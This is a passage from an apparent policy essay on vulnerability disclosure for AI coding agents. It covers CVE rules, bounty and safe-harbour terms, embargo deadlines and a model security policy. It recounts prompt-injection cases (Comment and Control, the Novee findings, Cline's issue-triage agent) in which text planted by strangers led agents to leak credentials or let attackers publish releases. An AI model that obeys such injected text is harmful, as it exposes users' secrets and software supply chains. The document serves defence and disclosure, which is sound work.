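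Under the pilot, Anthropic therefore cannot assign a CVE ID to a flaw in OpenAI's Codex. The pilot could matter more for volunteer-run agents, plugins and MCP servers whose developers have no CNA. A volunteer who is away for a long weekend could return to find a public record of a flaw in her project, although the pilot participant would have had to notify her first.

The larger worry is the volume of disclosures. Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that by 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and only 97 of them had a confirmed patch. At its August meeting, the CVE Board reaffirmed that the pilot operates within the existing rules. It also asked a small group to look at scope, duplicate findings and credit, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026).

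A separate change affects coding agents more directly. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan, with authority over the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes. OpenAI already had this role for its own products. Both companies now decide first whether a flaw in their agents gets an identifier. This gives them no more power than conventional software makers have, but it removes one practical excuse for not assigning an identifier. Cerkovnik has since joined Anthropic as head of vulnerability disclosure, according to a personnel notice in SecurityWeek.

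### Comment and Control

The case that drew most attention to missing advisories began in October 2025, when the researcher Aonan Guan reported a flaw to Anthropic. He then found the same pattern in agents from Google and GitHub, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, and published the work in April 2026 as "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies the three products as Google's Gemini CLI Action, GitHub's Copilot agent and Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities.

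All three agents ran in GitHub Actions and read text that strangers can write, such as the title of a pull request or a comment on an issue. They could also run commands and had access to credentials. An injection could make an agent collect those credentials and publish them through GitHub, for example in a comment or a log. The Anthropic and Google workflows started automatically when the text arrived, but a developer had to assign the issue to Copilot first.

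The three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them, but their responses differed:

| Maker | Bounty | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one system tool and added to its documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | Classified the problem as a known architectural limitation |

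The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier by the time the research appeared. Anthropic had known about the flaw for about six months. It had asked Guan whether the technique could steal more sensitive credentials, and raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 when he confirmed that it could. GitHub first told him it could not reproduce the problem and already knew about it, then paid him in March.

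Guan's main complaint was about users on old versions. A project that runs one of these agents specifies a version in a workflow file and may stay on it for months. Security scanners check these files against published advisories, so they don't warn about a flaw that has no advisory. Anthropic did update its documentation, but a team that set up the agent the previous summer has little reason to reread the set-up page.

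The companies had some reason to stay silent. An advisory normally names a fixed version, but none of them had a version that removed the underlying weakness, so calling one "fixed" could have misled users. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's new instructions left its agent with the same tools. He thought his attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, although he had not tried to bypass the fix completely. He described the injection as "not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process", which is close to GitHub's position that the limitation is architectural.

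GitHub also had a better reason than the other two not to publish a version notice. Its agent runs on GitHub's own servers, so customers probably had no old version to replace. Anthropic was not yet a CNA, but it could have requested a CVE identifier through GitHub, as thousands of projects do.

None of this justifies telling users nothing. Under the CVE Program's rules, a flaw can have an identifier before a fix exists. An advisory could have told projects to stop running the agents on strangers' contributions, remove credentials the agents did not need, and replace any that might have leaked. Anthropic had rated the flaw critical, and its users had to act to protect themselves. Either is a reason to disclose under the current rules. GitHub's claim of an architectural limitation explains why it had no patch, but customers needed to know about the limitation before they assigned a stranger's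 issue to the agent.

Once Guan had made the flaws public, anyone could have asked the responsible CNA for an identifier. Under the current rules, if the CNA refused or did not answer within 72 hours, a Root would have had to decide the matter.

### The Novee findings

In August 2026, four months after Guan's publication, Novee Security presented Elad Meged's attacks. Like Guan's, they stole credentials using text that a stranger could post. This time, users of two of the products received a formal notice.

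According to Underhill, Anthropic assigned the identifier CVE-2026-54316 only after several rounds of patches. Scanners can match on the identifier, but someone who installed an earlier patch could reasonably have believed that the problem was fixed. The CVE rules allow a CVE Numbering Authority to reuse an identifier for whatever an incomplete fix leaves behind. The record then has to make clear that the intermediate versions are still vulnerable, or users who pin their software to a specific version may stay on one of them.

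Google gave its advisory a severity score of 10.0 and presented the repair as a change in how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when nobody is there to answer a prompt. Underhill describes it as a breaking change, so some existing workflows would stop working until their owners adjusted them. A maker has good reason to announce such a change prominently, since customers will notice it anyway. The score was important because a busy team could easily mistake "a new trust model" for a product improvement and postpone the update.

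OpenAI's response reached fewer people. An attacker could influence later stages of OpenAI's own Codex workflow through its file of standing instructions, so OpenAI separated the stages and documented the file as untrusted input. This protected OpenAI's pipeline and warned people who read the documentation, but the researchers pointed out that other organisations with a similar workflow could still be vulnerable. OpenAI could also argue that these cases did not qualify for an identifier, because its assignment policy excludes misconfigurations.

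Copied configurations are difficult for the CVE system to handle. Vendors publish example workflows, and customers copy them into their own repositories. A harness update can fix a fault in the harness's own code, but correcting the vendor's example does not change the copies. A copy usually has no version number or link to the original, so a scanner that looks for old versions will miss it. A vendor can reduce the problem by putting the safe behaviour in the harness, as Google did, so that even an old workflow stops being dangerous once the harness is updated. If only the workflow can be corrected, the vendor should publish a description precise enough for owners to recognise their own copy.

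The change between April and August does not prove that makers have adopted a new policy. Meged had traced his attacks to specific decisions in the harness, which are easier to patch and to assign a number than a general susceptibility to injection. He had also kept going after each repair, while Guan did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix. Still, two makers described flaws of this type in ordinary advisories, with a number or a severity score and a fix that users could install, which undermines the claim that such flaws do not fit the format.

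### One flaw in four agents

In May 2026, the security firm AIR found the same flaw, Plugin4Shell, in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. It told the makers in June. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* covered the findings in September.

The flaw broke a protection for plugins, which are add-ons that developers install from a marketplace. A marketplace can pin a plugin to the exact code that someone reviewed, identified by a cryptographic fingerprint. The agents requested that code but did not check that they had received it, so an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute different code while the pin appeared intact. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the substituted code could reach people who had already installed the plugin, without any further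 action by them or misjudgment by a model.

This is a clear security boundary, and the four products shared the same failure. Their users nevertheless faced three different situations by 18 September:

| Product | Outcome | What a user could do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic patched it in version 2.1.179 | Update |
| Codex | OpenAI patched it in version 0.146.0 | Update |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix | Avoid plugins from code hosts that permit the substitution |
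| Gemini CLI | Google deprecated the product and released no patch | Move to another agent |

According to AIR's account, the variant that affects Copilot, Claude Code and Codex depends on a naming trick that GitHub blocks but some other code hosts allow. Microsoft could therefore have issued a useful advisory before it had a patch, telling Copilot customers to use only plugins hosted on GitHub until a fix was ready.

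Google's deprecation of Gemini CLI leaves every existing installation vulnerable indefinitely. Google recommends moving to Antigravity, which avoids this flaw because it does not use the pinning system that the attack defeats. Teams that relied on pinning should check what Antigravity offers in its place. Under the CVE rules, flaws in products that no longer receive fixes should still get identifiers, tagged as unsupported. A CVE record may be the only warning that reaches someone who installed Gemini CLI a year ago and has not followed the news since.

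From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make it harder for a commercial maker to withdraw a product instead of patching it. But the Act would not have required Microsoft to warn Copilot users before a fix existed, unless attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

A shared name such as Plugin4Shell can also obscure who is still at risk. The CVE rules require a single identifier when products are vulnerable because they share the same code, and recommend separate ones when they do not. Gemini CLI failed through a different mechanism from the other three products, so it should have its own identifier. The other three should each have one too, unless they share the vulnerable code. Separate records let a Codex user see which version is safe, while a single record for "AI coding agents" could look resolved once the first maker released a patch.

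AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filtering product, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the flaw as severe. But its recommendation goes against its business interests, because it concedes that no marketplace can guarantee protection and that the check has to happen inside the agent.

### When the dispute is about a protocol

With Plugin4Shell, each maker could fix its own product. That is harder when the alleged flaw is in a specification that everyone follows. Critics say MCP has such a flaw, and SecurityWeek has covered what it called a "by design" flaw in the protocol that could enable widespread supply-chain attacks. If a protocol's owner considers the disputed behaviour intended and declines to change it, there will be no central patch, and everyone who has built on the protocol becomes responsible for protecting users.

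Under the CVE Program's rules, if developers can use the specification safely, every known product that uses it unsafely must get its own identifier. If there is no safe way to use it, the specification gets a single identifier that covers all the products that use it. If the CNA is unsure, it should give each product its own identifier.

An owner who argues that the design is sound and that developers must add their own checks is therefore also saying that there are many separate vulnerabilities, each with a maker who needs to be told. The researcher may then have to file dozens of reports instead of one. Some of those makers will be CNAs with a right of first refusal, and others will be volunteers who have abandoned their projects. At a July forum on AI-assisted discovery, a CISA official said such cases are already difficult for CNAs of last resort. According to the CVE Program (2026),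 these CNAs often face incomplete technical information, suppliers too busy to confirm it, and dependencies for which nobody is clearly responsible.

Flaws in individual products can at least receive CVE identifiers while the argument about the protocol continues. The Next Web mentions three such identifiers for flaws in Anthropic's own MCP server for the version-control system Git, through which a malicious repository could introduce backdoors. Users could learn of those flaws even if no one had settled whether MCP itself was at fault.

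An owner who refuses to change a protocol can still document how to use it safely. Developers would then know which checks they have to add, a CNA could judge each product against that standard, and a researcher could show that a particular MCP server fails to meet it. If the owner cannot describe a safe method that developers can realistically follow, that is evidence for assigning a single identifier to the specification.

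### Who should notify whom

If a software maker that is a CNA learns of a vulnerability in a component it uses, the CVE rules require it to notify the component's supplier and give that supplier the first chance to assign an identifier, provided the supplier is also a CNA. The rules contain no similar duty to contact the maker of each product that includes the component. Instead, those makers are supposed to notice the public record. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat explained that this often fails because component names are inconsistent and records are incomplete, so companies struggle to work out which of their products a flaw affects.

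For coding agents, a sensible way to divide the work is by who can change the part that failed and who knows which people need to act. These are often different parties.

| Party | What it should announce | Who needs to hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A model update that makes injections noticeably more or less likely to succeed; a failure in a hosted safeguard | Makers of harnesses that use the model, and customers whose data may have leaked |
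| Harness maker | Failed permission checks, approval prompts or sandboxes, with the affected and fixed versions | All users, through an advisory and a CVE identifier |
| Plugin or MCP server author | Flaws in its own code; loss of control over its repository or account | Its users, the marketplace and the makers of agents that install it |
| Workflow owner, the project or company that runs an agent in its pipeline | Exposed secrets and altered releases | People who install its software, and anyone known to have copied the workflow |

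The harness maker has the most to do because it controls the limits that usually fail, and because its users may not know which model or plugins the agent relies on. It should warn people that an approval prompt can fail to appear, even if the model provider has not yet solved prompt injection. A model provider cannot write a useful notice about a harness it has never seen, but it can tell harness makers when a safety-relevant behaviour changes so that they can retest their products.

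Plugin authors should tell users when someone else has taken over their plugin, a situation conventional advisories rarely cover. In earlier research, AIR found 925 agent skills that attackers had taken over from their original maintainers, and these had reached 134,000 agents. In such a case, there may be no flawed version to report, because the original code was harmless and only its owner changed. The author may also have lost access to the channel where users would expect a warning. The marketplace then has to remove the plugin and notify the people who installed it, and an agent maker that can block the plugin remotely should do so.

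In the hypothetical case, the researcher should first tell the harness maker, because its agent skipped the approval prompt for build files. The maker can fix the prompt, assign an identifier and publish an advisory with the measured success rate. It should also tell the model provider how the injection worked, in case the provider can make the model more resistant, but it can publish the advisory without waiting for the provider.

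The library's maintainer has a separate job that the harness maker cannot do for her. The agent pushed a change to the file that controls her releases, so she needs to find out whether any release used it. If one did, she should withdraw that release, replace any credentials the build could reach and publish an advisory under the library's name. People who install her library may never have heard of the coding agent and would have no reason to read an advisory about it.

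## What may researchers test, and when may they publish?

Researchers are safest when they test an agent with their own accounts, repositories and dummy secrets, under a policy that authorises the work. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask outsiders to wait for permission before publishing, but each reserves the right to publish flaws in other people's software without permission.

### What safe harbour removes

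Testing a computer system without permission can break anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Bypassing a technical protection can also break a copyright law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and many adversarial tests breach a product's terms of service. HackerOne considers many anti-hacking laws outdated and so broad that they could apply to researchers who act in good faith.

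With a coding agent, the risk depends on where the test runs. A researcher who runs the harness on his own laptop, with his own files, reaches nobody else's computer until the harness queries the model. Those queries usually go to the provider's servers, where its terms apply. The provider can enforce those terms without a court by closing his account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that the implied threat of a ban already discourages safety research.

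In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge people under the anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, as HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, points out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. The DMCA has an exemption for security research, but it must be renewed periodically. Comments on the latest renewal were due on 28 September 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

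A safe harbour removes the legal risk from the maker. GitHub promises not to take civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It declares research within the policy "authorized" under both laws, which matters because the anti-hacking law punishes access without authorisation. It also waives conflicting site policies for that research.

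No company can make these promises for another. If a researcher tests GitHub's agent through another company's MCP server, GitHub's safe harbour protects him only from GitHub. If his report affects the other company, GitHub will pass on the substance only after that company promises in writing not to take legal action, and GitHub will not reveal his identity without his permission.

### Who judges good faith, and is the model covered?

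A safe harbour protects researchers less when the company that could sue them also decides who qualifies. Under the bounty rules that cover Claude Code, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, though it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows the guidelines. GitHub also reserves this decision for itself.

HackerOne advises against this. It wants the two sides to try to agree and, if they can't, to look to common best practice. It also thinks a company should not withdraw protection because of a later disagreement. But HackerOne names no arbitrator, so a researcher in a dispute might still need a lawyer.

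HackerOne (2026) launched a separate safe harbour for AI research in January. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith testing for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so researchers do not need to have found a conventional security flaw. A company that adopts it promises not to sue over attempts to bypass its technical protections, and exempts the research from conflicting terms of service. Adopting it does not widen a programme's scope, so a company can protect a kind of research without paying for the results.

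| Terms | Who judges good faith | Testing of model behaviour | Conflicting terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's bounty | GitHub alone | No specific rule | Waived for research within the policy |
| Anthropic's bounty, May 2026 | Anthropic alone | Out of scope | No waiver |
| OpenAI's security bounty, November 2025 copy | Researchers must follow listed rules | Protected, but normally unpaid | The bounty policy takes precedence |
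| HackerOne's AI statement | Both sides should try to agree | Protected | Waived for good-faith AI research |

The column on model behaviour matters most for prompt injection, because researchers have to manipulate the model to test the harness. OpenAI's safe harbour covers research on model problems that follows its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), its general policy for outside reports, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Someone who plants text to make Claude Code skip an approval prompt is testing Anthropic's harness, but arguably also testing its model adversarially. Anthropic could settle this by stating that its safe harbour covers injections used to test a security boundary.

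HackerOne's standard terms might have filled this gap, but it is not clear that Anthropic offers them. The record of Anthropic's older programme, which it closed in May, shows that Anthropic adopted HackerOne's general safe harbour. In the record of the replacement bounty, the fields for the general and AI safe harbours are both blank. This does not prove that Anthropic rejected them, but a researcher should ask before relying on either.

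Academics have pressed for wider protection since at least 2024. An essay on AI evaluation and red teaming from the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that "sole discretion" clauses at Anthropic and Meta could deter good-faith research, and that the companies' protections covered only traditional security problems. OpenAI widened its safe harbour in response to an early draft of the essay. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), found that no major model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and urged policymakers to prioritise a safe harbour. These proposals would give people who study how models behave the protection that security researchers already have, and would address account bans as well as lawsuits.

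An attacker probing a model's safeguards looks much like a researcher doing so, so Anthropic vets the people who do this work. Its separate model safety bounty gives accepted participants free access to a version of the model for authorised red-teaming only. Vetting keeps out some bad actors, but it also lets a company choose who scrutinises it. Broader permission seems safe enough for coding agents, because a researcher can test an injection against a harness without trying to extract dangerous information from the model.

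### How to test an agent without harming anyone

OpenAI tells researchers to use only their own accounts, and Anthropic forbids attacks that would compromise other people's accounts. An injection test needs an attacker and a victim, so the researcher should control both. In the invented case, he could copy the library into a private repository, file the issue from a second account and run his own agent there. The repository should be private because other people's agents might read an issue planted in a public one and follow its instructions.

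Anthropic forbids researchers to extract or keep data, but the obvious way to prove that an agent leaks credentials is to make it leak one. A dummy key, which gives access to nothing, proves the flaw without exposing anyone. The agent should also run in a virtual machine with no real keys on it, since a manipulated model may pick up something the researcher didn't intend. If someone else's data appears, OpenAI requires the researcher to stop, report it immediately and delete every copy.

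Researchers should not test on other people's public projects or build pipelines. A pipeline may hold real release credentials, print its output in public logs and leave files for later jobs. Anthropic allows researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it, and that limit is hard to keep when a model chooses the next command.

Researchers need separate permission to test connected services, which is why OpenAI requires MCP tests to follow third parties' terms. A researcher can usually test whether an agent will post private code to a chat service without involving an outside company, by connecting the agent to an imitation server on their own machine.

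Tests on a vendor's own live repository are harder to judge. Novee's attacks on three vendors' repositories showed that the vendors' actual settings were vulnerable, which tests on a copy could not have shown. Anthropic accepts reports about pipelines in repositories within its bounty's scope, so it evidently expects researchers to examine them. But a test there may still affect outside contributors, and it uses GitHub's servers, which Anthropic cannot give permission to use. A researcher should therefore read the configuration, reproduce the flaw in a copy and ask before testing the original. GitHub gives such a request significant weight when deciding whether someone acted in good faith.

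Researchers should also identify themselves. Anthropic requires them to register test accounts with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne name. An anonymous test can waste the time of people investigating a real attack.

### One rule for reports received, another for reports sent

Anthropic asks researchers who report a flaw not to reveal even its existence until they have "written confirmation" from the company. Anthropic says it fully supports the right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation.

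OpenAI's bounty rules similarly require researchers to keep details confidential until OpenAI authorises publication, but OpenAI aims to do so within 90 days of receiving the report. Its safety bounty follows the same rules with some additions, according to SecurityWeek. In its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI asks reporters to stay silent while it works on a fix and offers to agree a timetable afterwards.

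Both companies also use AI to find flaws in other people's software, and have published policies for reporting them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets short deadlines for reports sent from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadlines, but lists circumstances in which OpenAI may publish without consent. A dash in the table means the company's terms described here do not cover the point.

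| Situation | Reports to Anthropic | Anthropic's reports to others | Reports to OpenAI | OpenAI's reports to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for publishing | None | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others; 90 days until the end of 2026 | None; OpenAI aims to authorise publication within 90 days | None |
| Recipient asks for more time | – | 14 more days if it is making progress | – | Case by case |
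| Recipient does not reply | – | Outside coordinator after 15 days, then publication at the deadline | – | OpenAI may publish |
| Attackers are exploiting the flaw | – | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | – | OpenAI may publish |

Both companies apply different disclosure terms to themselves than to others. Anthropic sets a deadline for other makers but not for itself. OpenAI leaves the timing open in both directions but always keeps the final decision. It may publish if a maker ignores its report, but its terms don't let researchers do the same if OpenAI ignores theirs. OpenAI also generally declines to join other companies' bounty programmes, so it avoids the kind of confidentiality terms it sets for others.

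Some of the difference is reasonable. Much of the software these companies examine is open source, so anyone with a capable model could find the same flaw. A flaw in a hosted service may be harder for outsiders to find, and the provider can repair it for everyone at once. But Claude Code and Codex also run on customers' machines, where attackers can study them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that when Anthropic shortened its deadlines, it argued that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The same argument applies to Anthropic's own harness. Anthropic had known about the Comment and Control flaw for about six months when the researchers published it, roughly twice the 90 days it currently allows other makers.

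Google asks researchers who plan to publish for reasonable advance notice rather than permission. It will also automatically publish reports submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix.

### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose editor extension had about five million installs by early 2026. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an AI agent, built on Claude, to sort new issues in their repository. The agent could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing an issue. Its direct permissions were narrow, but it shared a store of cached files with the job that published nightly test versions. That job held credentials that could also publish the normal releases. An attacker could therefore use the text of an issue to gain control over what Cline's users installed.

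The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December. He tested the injection in a copy of the repository, with his own model account, and inferred what the credentials could do from how the stores assign them. Khan's *Clinejection* lists his attempts to report the flaw. On 1 January 2026 he filed a private report through GitHub and emailed Cline's security address. He wrote to one of its developers on 8 January, after another researcher had asked the team for help, and messaged the chief executive on 18 January. He tried the security address again on 7 February and got only a ticket number.

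Meanwhile, someone else had apparently found the flaw. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that suggested tampering. Khan could not tell whether an attacker or another researcher was responsible.

Khan published on 9 February, 39 days after his first report. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked, and Khan passed the warning on. On 11 February Cline told him that it had replaced all the credentials, found no unauthorised releases and saw no need for users to act.

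*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, explains that staff had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, but the exposed one still worked. On 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines without asking. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. By then people had downloaded the package roughly 4,000 times, according to StepSecurity's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's advisory appeared in the public database on 19 February, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026).

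Rizwan is generous in calling the payload benign on the grounds that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the attacker changed nothing else. OpenClaw is an agent that can run commands, and thousands of people may have received it without knowing. The attacker could just as easily have installed something that stole their keys.

Cline had a private reporting form and a security address, but nobody acted on what arrived there. The repair took half an hour once people knew about the flaw, which makes the five weeks of silence hard to excuse. Cline has since acknowledged that its response was unacceptable and promised a formal process with set response times. It also now checks that a replaced credential has stopped working.

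Publication probably did not cause the attack. The suspicious failures came before Khan's post, and anyone who first learned of the flaw from it had only minutes to exploit it before Cline closed the route. Publication more likely limited the damage, because it led Cline to replace the tokens for its editor extension, which had far more users. The link between the January failures and the February package is still an inference, since neither Khan nor Cline has identified the attacker.

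Khan can be criticised for publishing a detailed account of the attack while the flaw was still open. His timeline lists no approach to an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC, which Anthropic's new policy would call for after 15 days. A shorter notice, telling Cline to switch off the workflow and users to stop automatic updates, might have worked as quickly. But it would not have kept the flaw secret for long, because the workflow was public and other researchers had already described the same kind of mistake.

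### Does a long embargo still protect users?

An embargo is the period in which the people who know about a flaw agree to keep it private. It helps users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and AI tools shorten that time by helping attackers find the flaw independently or work it out from a fix or a hint.

Recent cases suggest that attackers may learn of a flaw before its fix is released. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported in August 2026 that attackers were probing his website about ten minutes after developers had shared a fix for discussion. He wrote that a release within a week or two would normally be reasonable (quoted in Willison 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). He also found that his own agents could rediscover the flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AIs Compress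 Exploit Timeline*). In October, Willison reported, details of two serious flaws in the web language PHP leaked during coordinated disclosure, and exploits circulated the night before the fix came out.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now assumes that attackers can turn a patch into an attack immediately, which it calls a reasonable but imperfect model. It used to give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix before it published details. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days and will cut the 90-day deadline to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028.

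Anthropic accepts much of this argument but still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Project Zero thinks such a delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero's view is more convincing for a coding agent whose code is public, because attackers can see from the fix where to look. Keeping the technical write-up private for a few weeks may still stop less capable attackers, but withholding the advisory mainly keeps users from learning that they should update.

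The case against secrecy before a fix exists is less certain. Anthropic reports that different parties are rediscovering the same bugs more often, but ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, which quotes the company, gives no rate. Some maintainers would go further than either company. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) quotes a developer who was "sorely tempted" to treat every flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a flaw that one model found after a long and expensive search may stay private for months.

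OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the growth of AI-assisted research. It argues that models will find more complex bugs, which may take longer to repair properly, so it leaves disclosure timelines open. It was published before most of the evidence about rapid attacks. Its point about repairs is still fair, but attackers do not slow down because a repair is difficult.

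Short deadlines can also fail because makers don't have time to meet them. Makers consulted by Project Zero warned that a sudden change could push them to fix the bugs it reports before more serious ones, or lead some to stop trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. In ITPro, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted burnout among maintainers. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that in 2026 volunteer projects had fixed all but one of the bugs her team reported within 30 days, and the other took 31.

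Anthropic's figures are much less encouraging. By 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling Anthropic. Project Zero also sends fewer reports and chooses serious flaws with a demonstrated impact. Volunteers can evidently fix a few well-documented bugs in a month, but that doesn't mean they can handle thousands. To allow for this, Anthropic has offered to agree a pace with each project and has given maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had already passed its current deadline.

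For coding agents, how long an embargo should last depends on the repair. Cline needed half an hour to switch off a workflow, so even 30 days would have been generous. Redesigning a permission check in a harness may take a few weeks, and the maker should develop the fix privately and release it with the advisory. If the weakness lies in the model and no complete fix is likely, the maker can publish protective steps first and hold back the working attack while users take those steps.

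## What should a complete policy say?

A complete disclosure policy for a coding agent covers what any SECURITY.md should. It also lists the limits the project promises the agent will enforce in each mode, and counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability when one of those limits fails. The model policy in this section is for Joiner, an invented open-source agent that edits files, runs commands and opens pull requests. The full policy is meant for a project with paid staff, but there is also a ten-line version for a single volunteer.

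### Published templates and threat models

Many makers of AI agents have no policy to adapt. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reports. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

General templates cover the basics. *Security resources for projects*, by CNCF TAG Security, includes draft files for a security policy, a contact list and an incident plan. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source infrastructure software, also publishes *Handling Vulnerability Reports* (2026), a guide for small and medium projects. This guide recommends that reporting instructions include a threat model, a report format and a timeline, but it does not cover permission modes or attacks that work only some of the time.

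The closest published example for an agent is Apache Magpie's November 2026 threat model, which contains 36 numbered promises and 17 disclaimers. Each promise includes its conditions, the symptom of a failure and a severity. If a report matches neither a promise nor a disclaimer, the maintainers must escalate it instead of closing it. Joiner's policy uses the same numbering and a similar rule for unmatched reports, but differs on automatic modes. Magpie lists modes that skip approval as unsupported for almost everything that changes data. Developers will use such modes in a coding agent anyway, so Joiner's maintainers state what they still guarantee in each mode.

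Smooth is a coding agent that runs its tools inside a small virtual machine. Its *Security — Threat Model* pairs each threat with a scenario and a defence, then lists the threats that Smooth cannot stop. To avoid injections hidden in project files, it advises keeping Smooth away from untrusted codebases. Joiner's users cannot follow that advice if they want help with strangers' issues, so Joiner's promises have to hold even when the repository is hostile.

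Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* organises threats by trust boundary, starting with the prompts, approvals and settings that people give an agent. This helps designers decide where to put checks, but researchers also need to know which failed checks the maintainers will accept as vulnerabilities.

### Contact and supported versions

> *Clause 1, contact.* Report vulnerabilities through the private form on this repository's Security tab. If the form fails, or nobody replies within seven days, email the address in the README. Two maintainers read that inbox. Please do not open a public issue. If you are unsure whether something qualifies, report it anyway.

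A single reporting channel can fail without anyone noticing. Mindgard wrote to the address in Cursor's security.txt file and received no confirmation, which Cursor later blamed on a broken automation. OpenSSF recommends providing an email address even where a private form exists, and giving at least two people permission to create advisories. The last sentence of the clause follows Promptfoo's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which covers a tool for testing AI applications.

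The maintainers have to test both channels regularly and sort through more mail. A volunteer also has to find a second person. One OpenSSF project names two people and then gives the foundation's address as a last resort, but an independent project has no foundation to list. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a shared response team that will maintain critical packages with no active maintainer. It may not cover a small agent whose maintainer is on holiday, because the agent may not count as critical and the maintainer may still count as active.

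> *Clause 2, versions.* We fix vulnerabilities only in the latest release. We accept reports about older releases and will state in the advisory which ones are affected.

Supporting only one release keeps the work manageable, and naming the affected older releases helps people who pinned their version. To name them, the maintainers must find out when each flaw entered the code. Supporting only one release also means that users may have to accept new features to get a security fix.

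### Threat model and promises

> *Clause 3, threat model.* We trust the user, the user's account on the machine, and settings the user wrote. We do not trust repositories, issues, web pages, tool results, or settings that arrive with a repository. We do not trust the model, because text it reads can steer it. We trust the code of plugins the user installs, but not the text they return. Joiner protects the user's credentials, files outside the project, and the project's branches and releases.

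The most important distinction is between settings the user wrote and settings that came with a download. OpenCode's policy treats the two alike. Promptfoo handles a similar problem by treating its configuration files as trusted code, but it still accepts reports that ordinary data ran as code in a way the operator had not configured.

This clause is short, but it restricts Joiner's design. Joiner cannot simply apply a repository's settings when it starts. Whenever the maintainers add a feature that reads a file, they have to consider who might have written it.

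> *Clause 4, promises.* Joiner enforces the limits in this table. If it fails to enforce one, we treat the failure as a vulnerability.

| Mode | Promise |
|---|---|
| Every mode | P1. Opening a repository runs none of its code and applies none of its settings until the user agrees. |
| | P2. An approval prompt appears before the action and shows the real file or command. |
| | P3. Without approval, neither Joiner's edit tool nor a sandboxed command can change a protected file. The documentation lists these files, which include build files and Joiner's own rules. |
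| | P4. If a security check cannot run, Joiner blocks the action. |
| Ask, edit and auto | P5. Joiner asks before it reads a file outside the project, contacts a new network address, pushes a branch or opens a pull request. |
| Ask (default) | P6. Joiner asks before every edit and command. |
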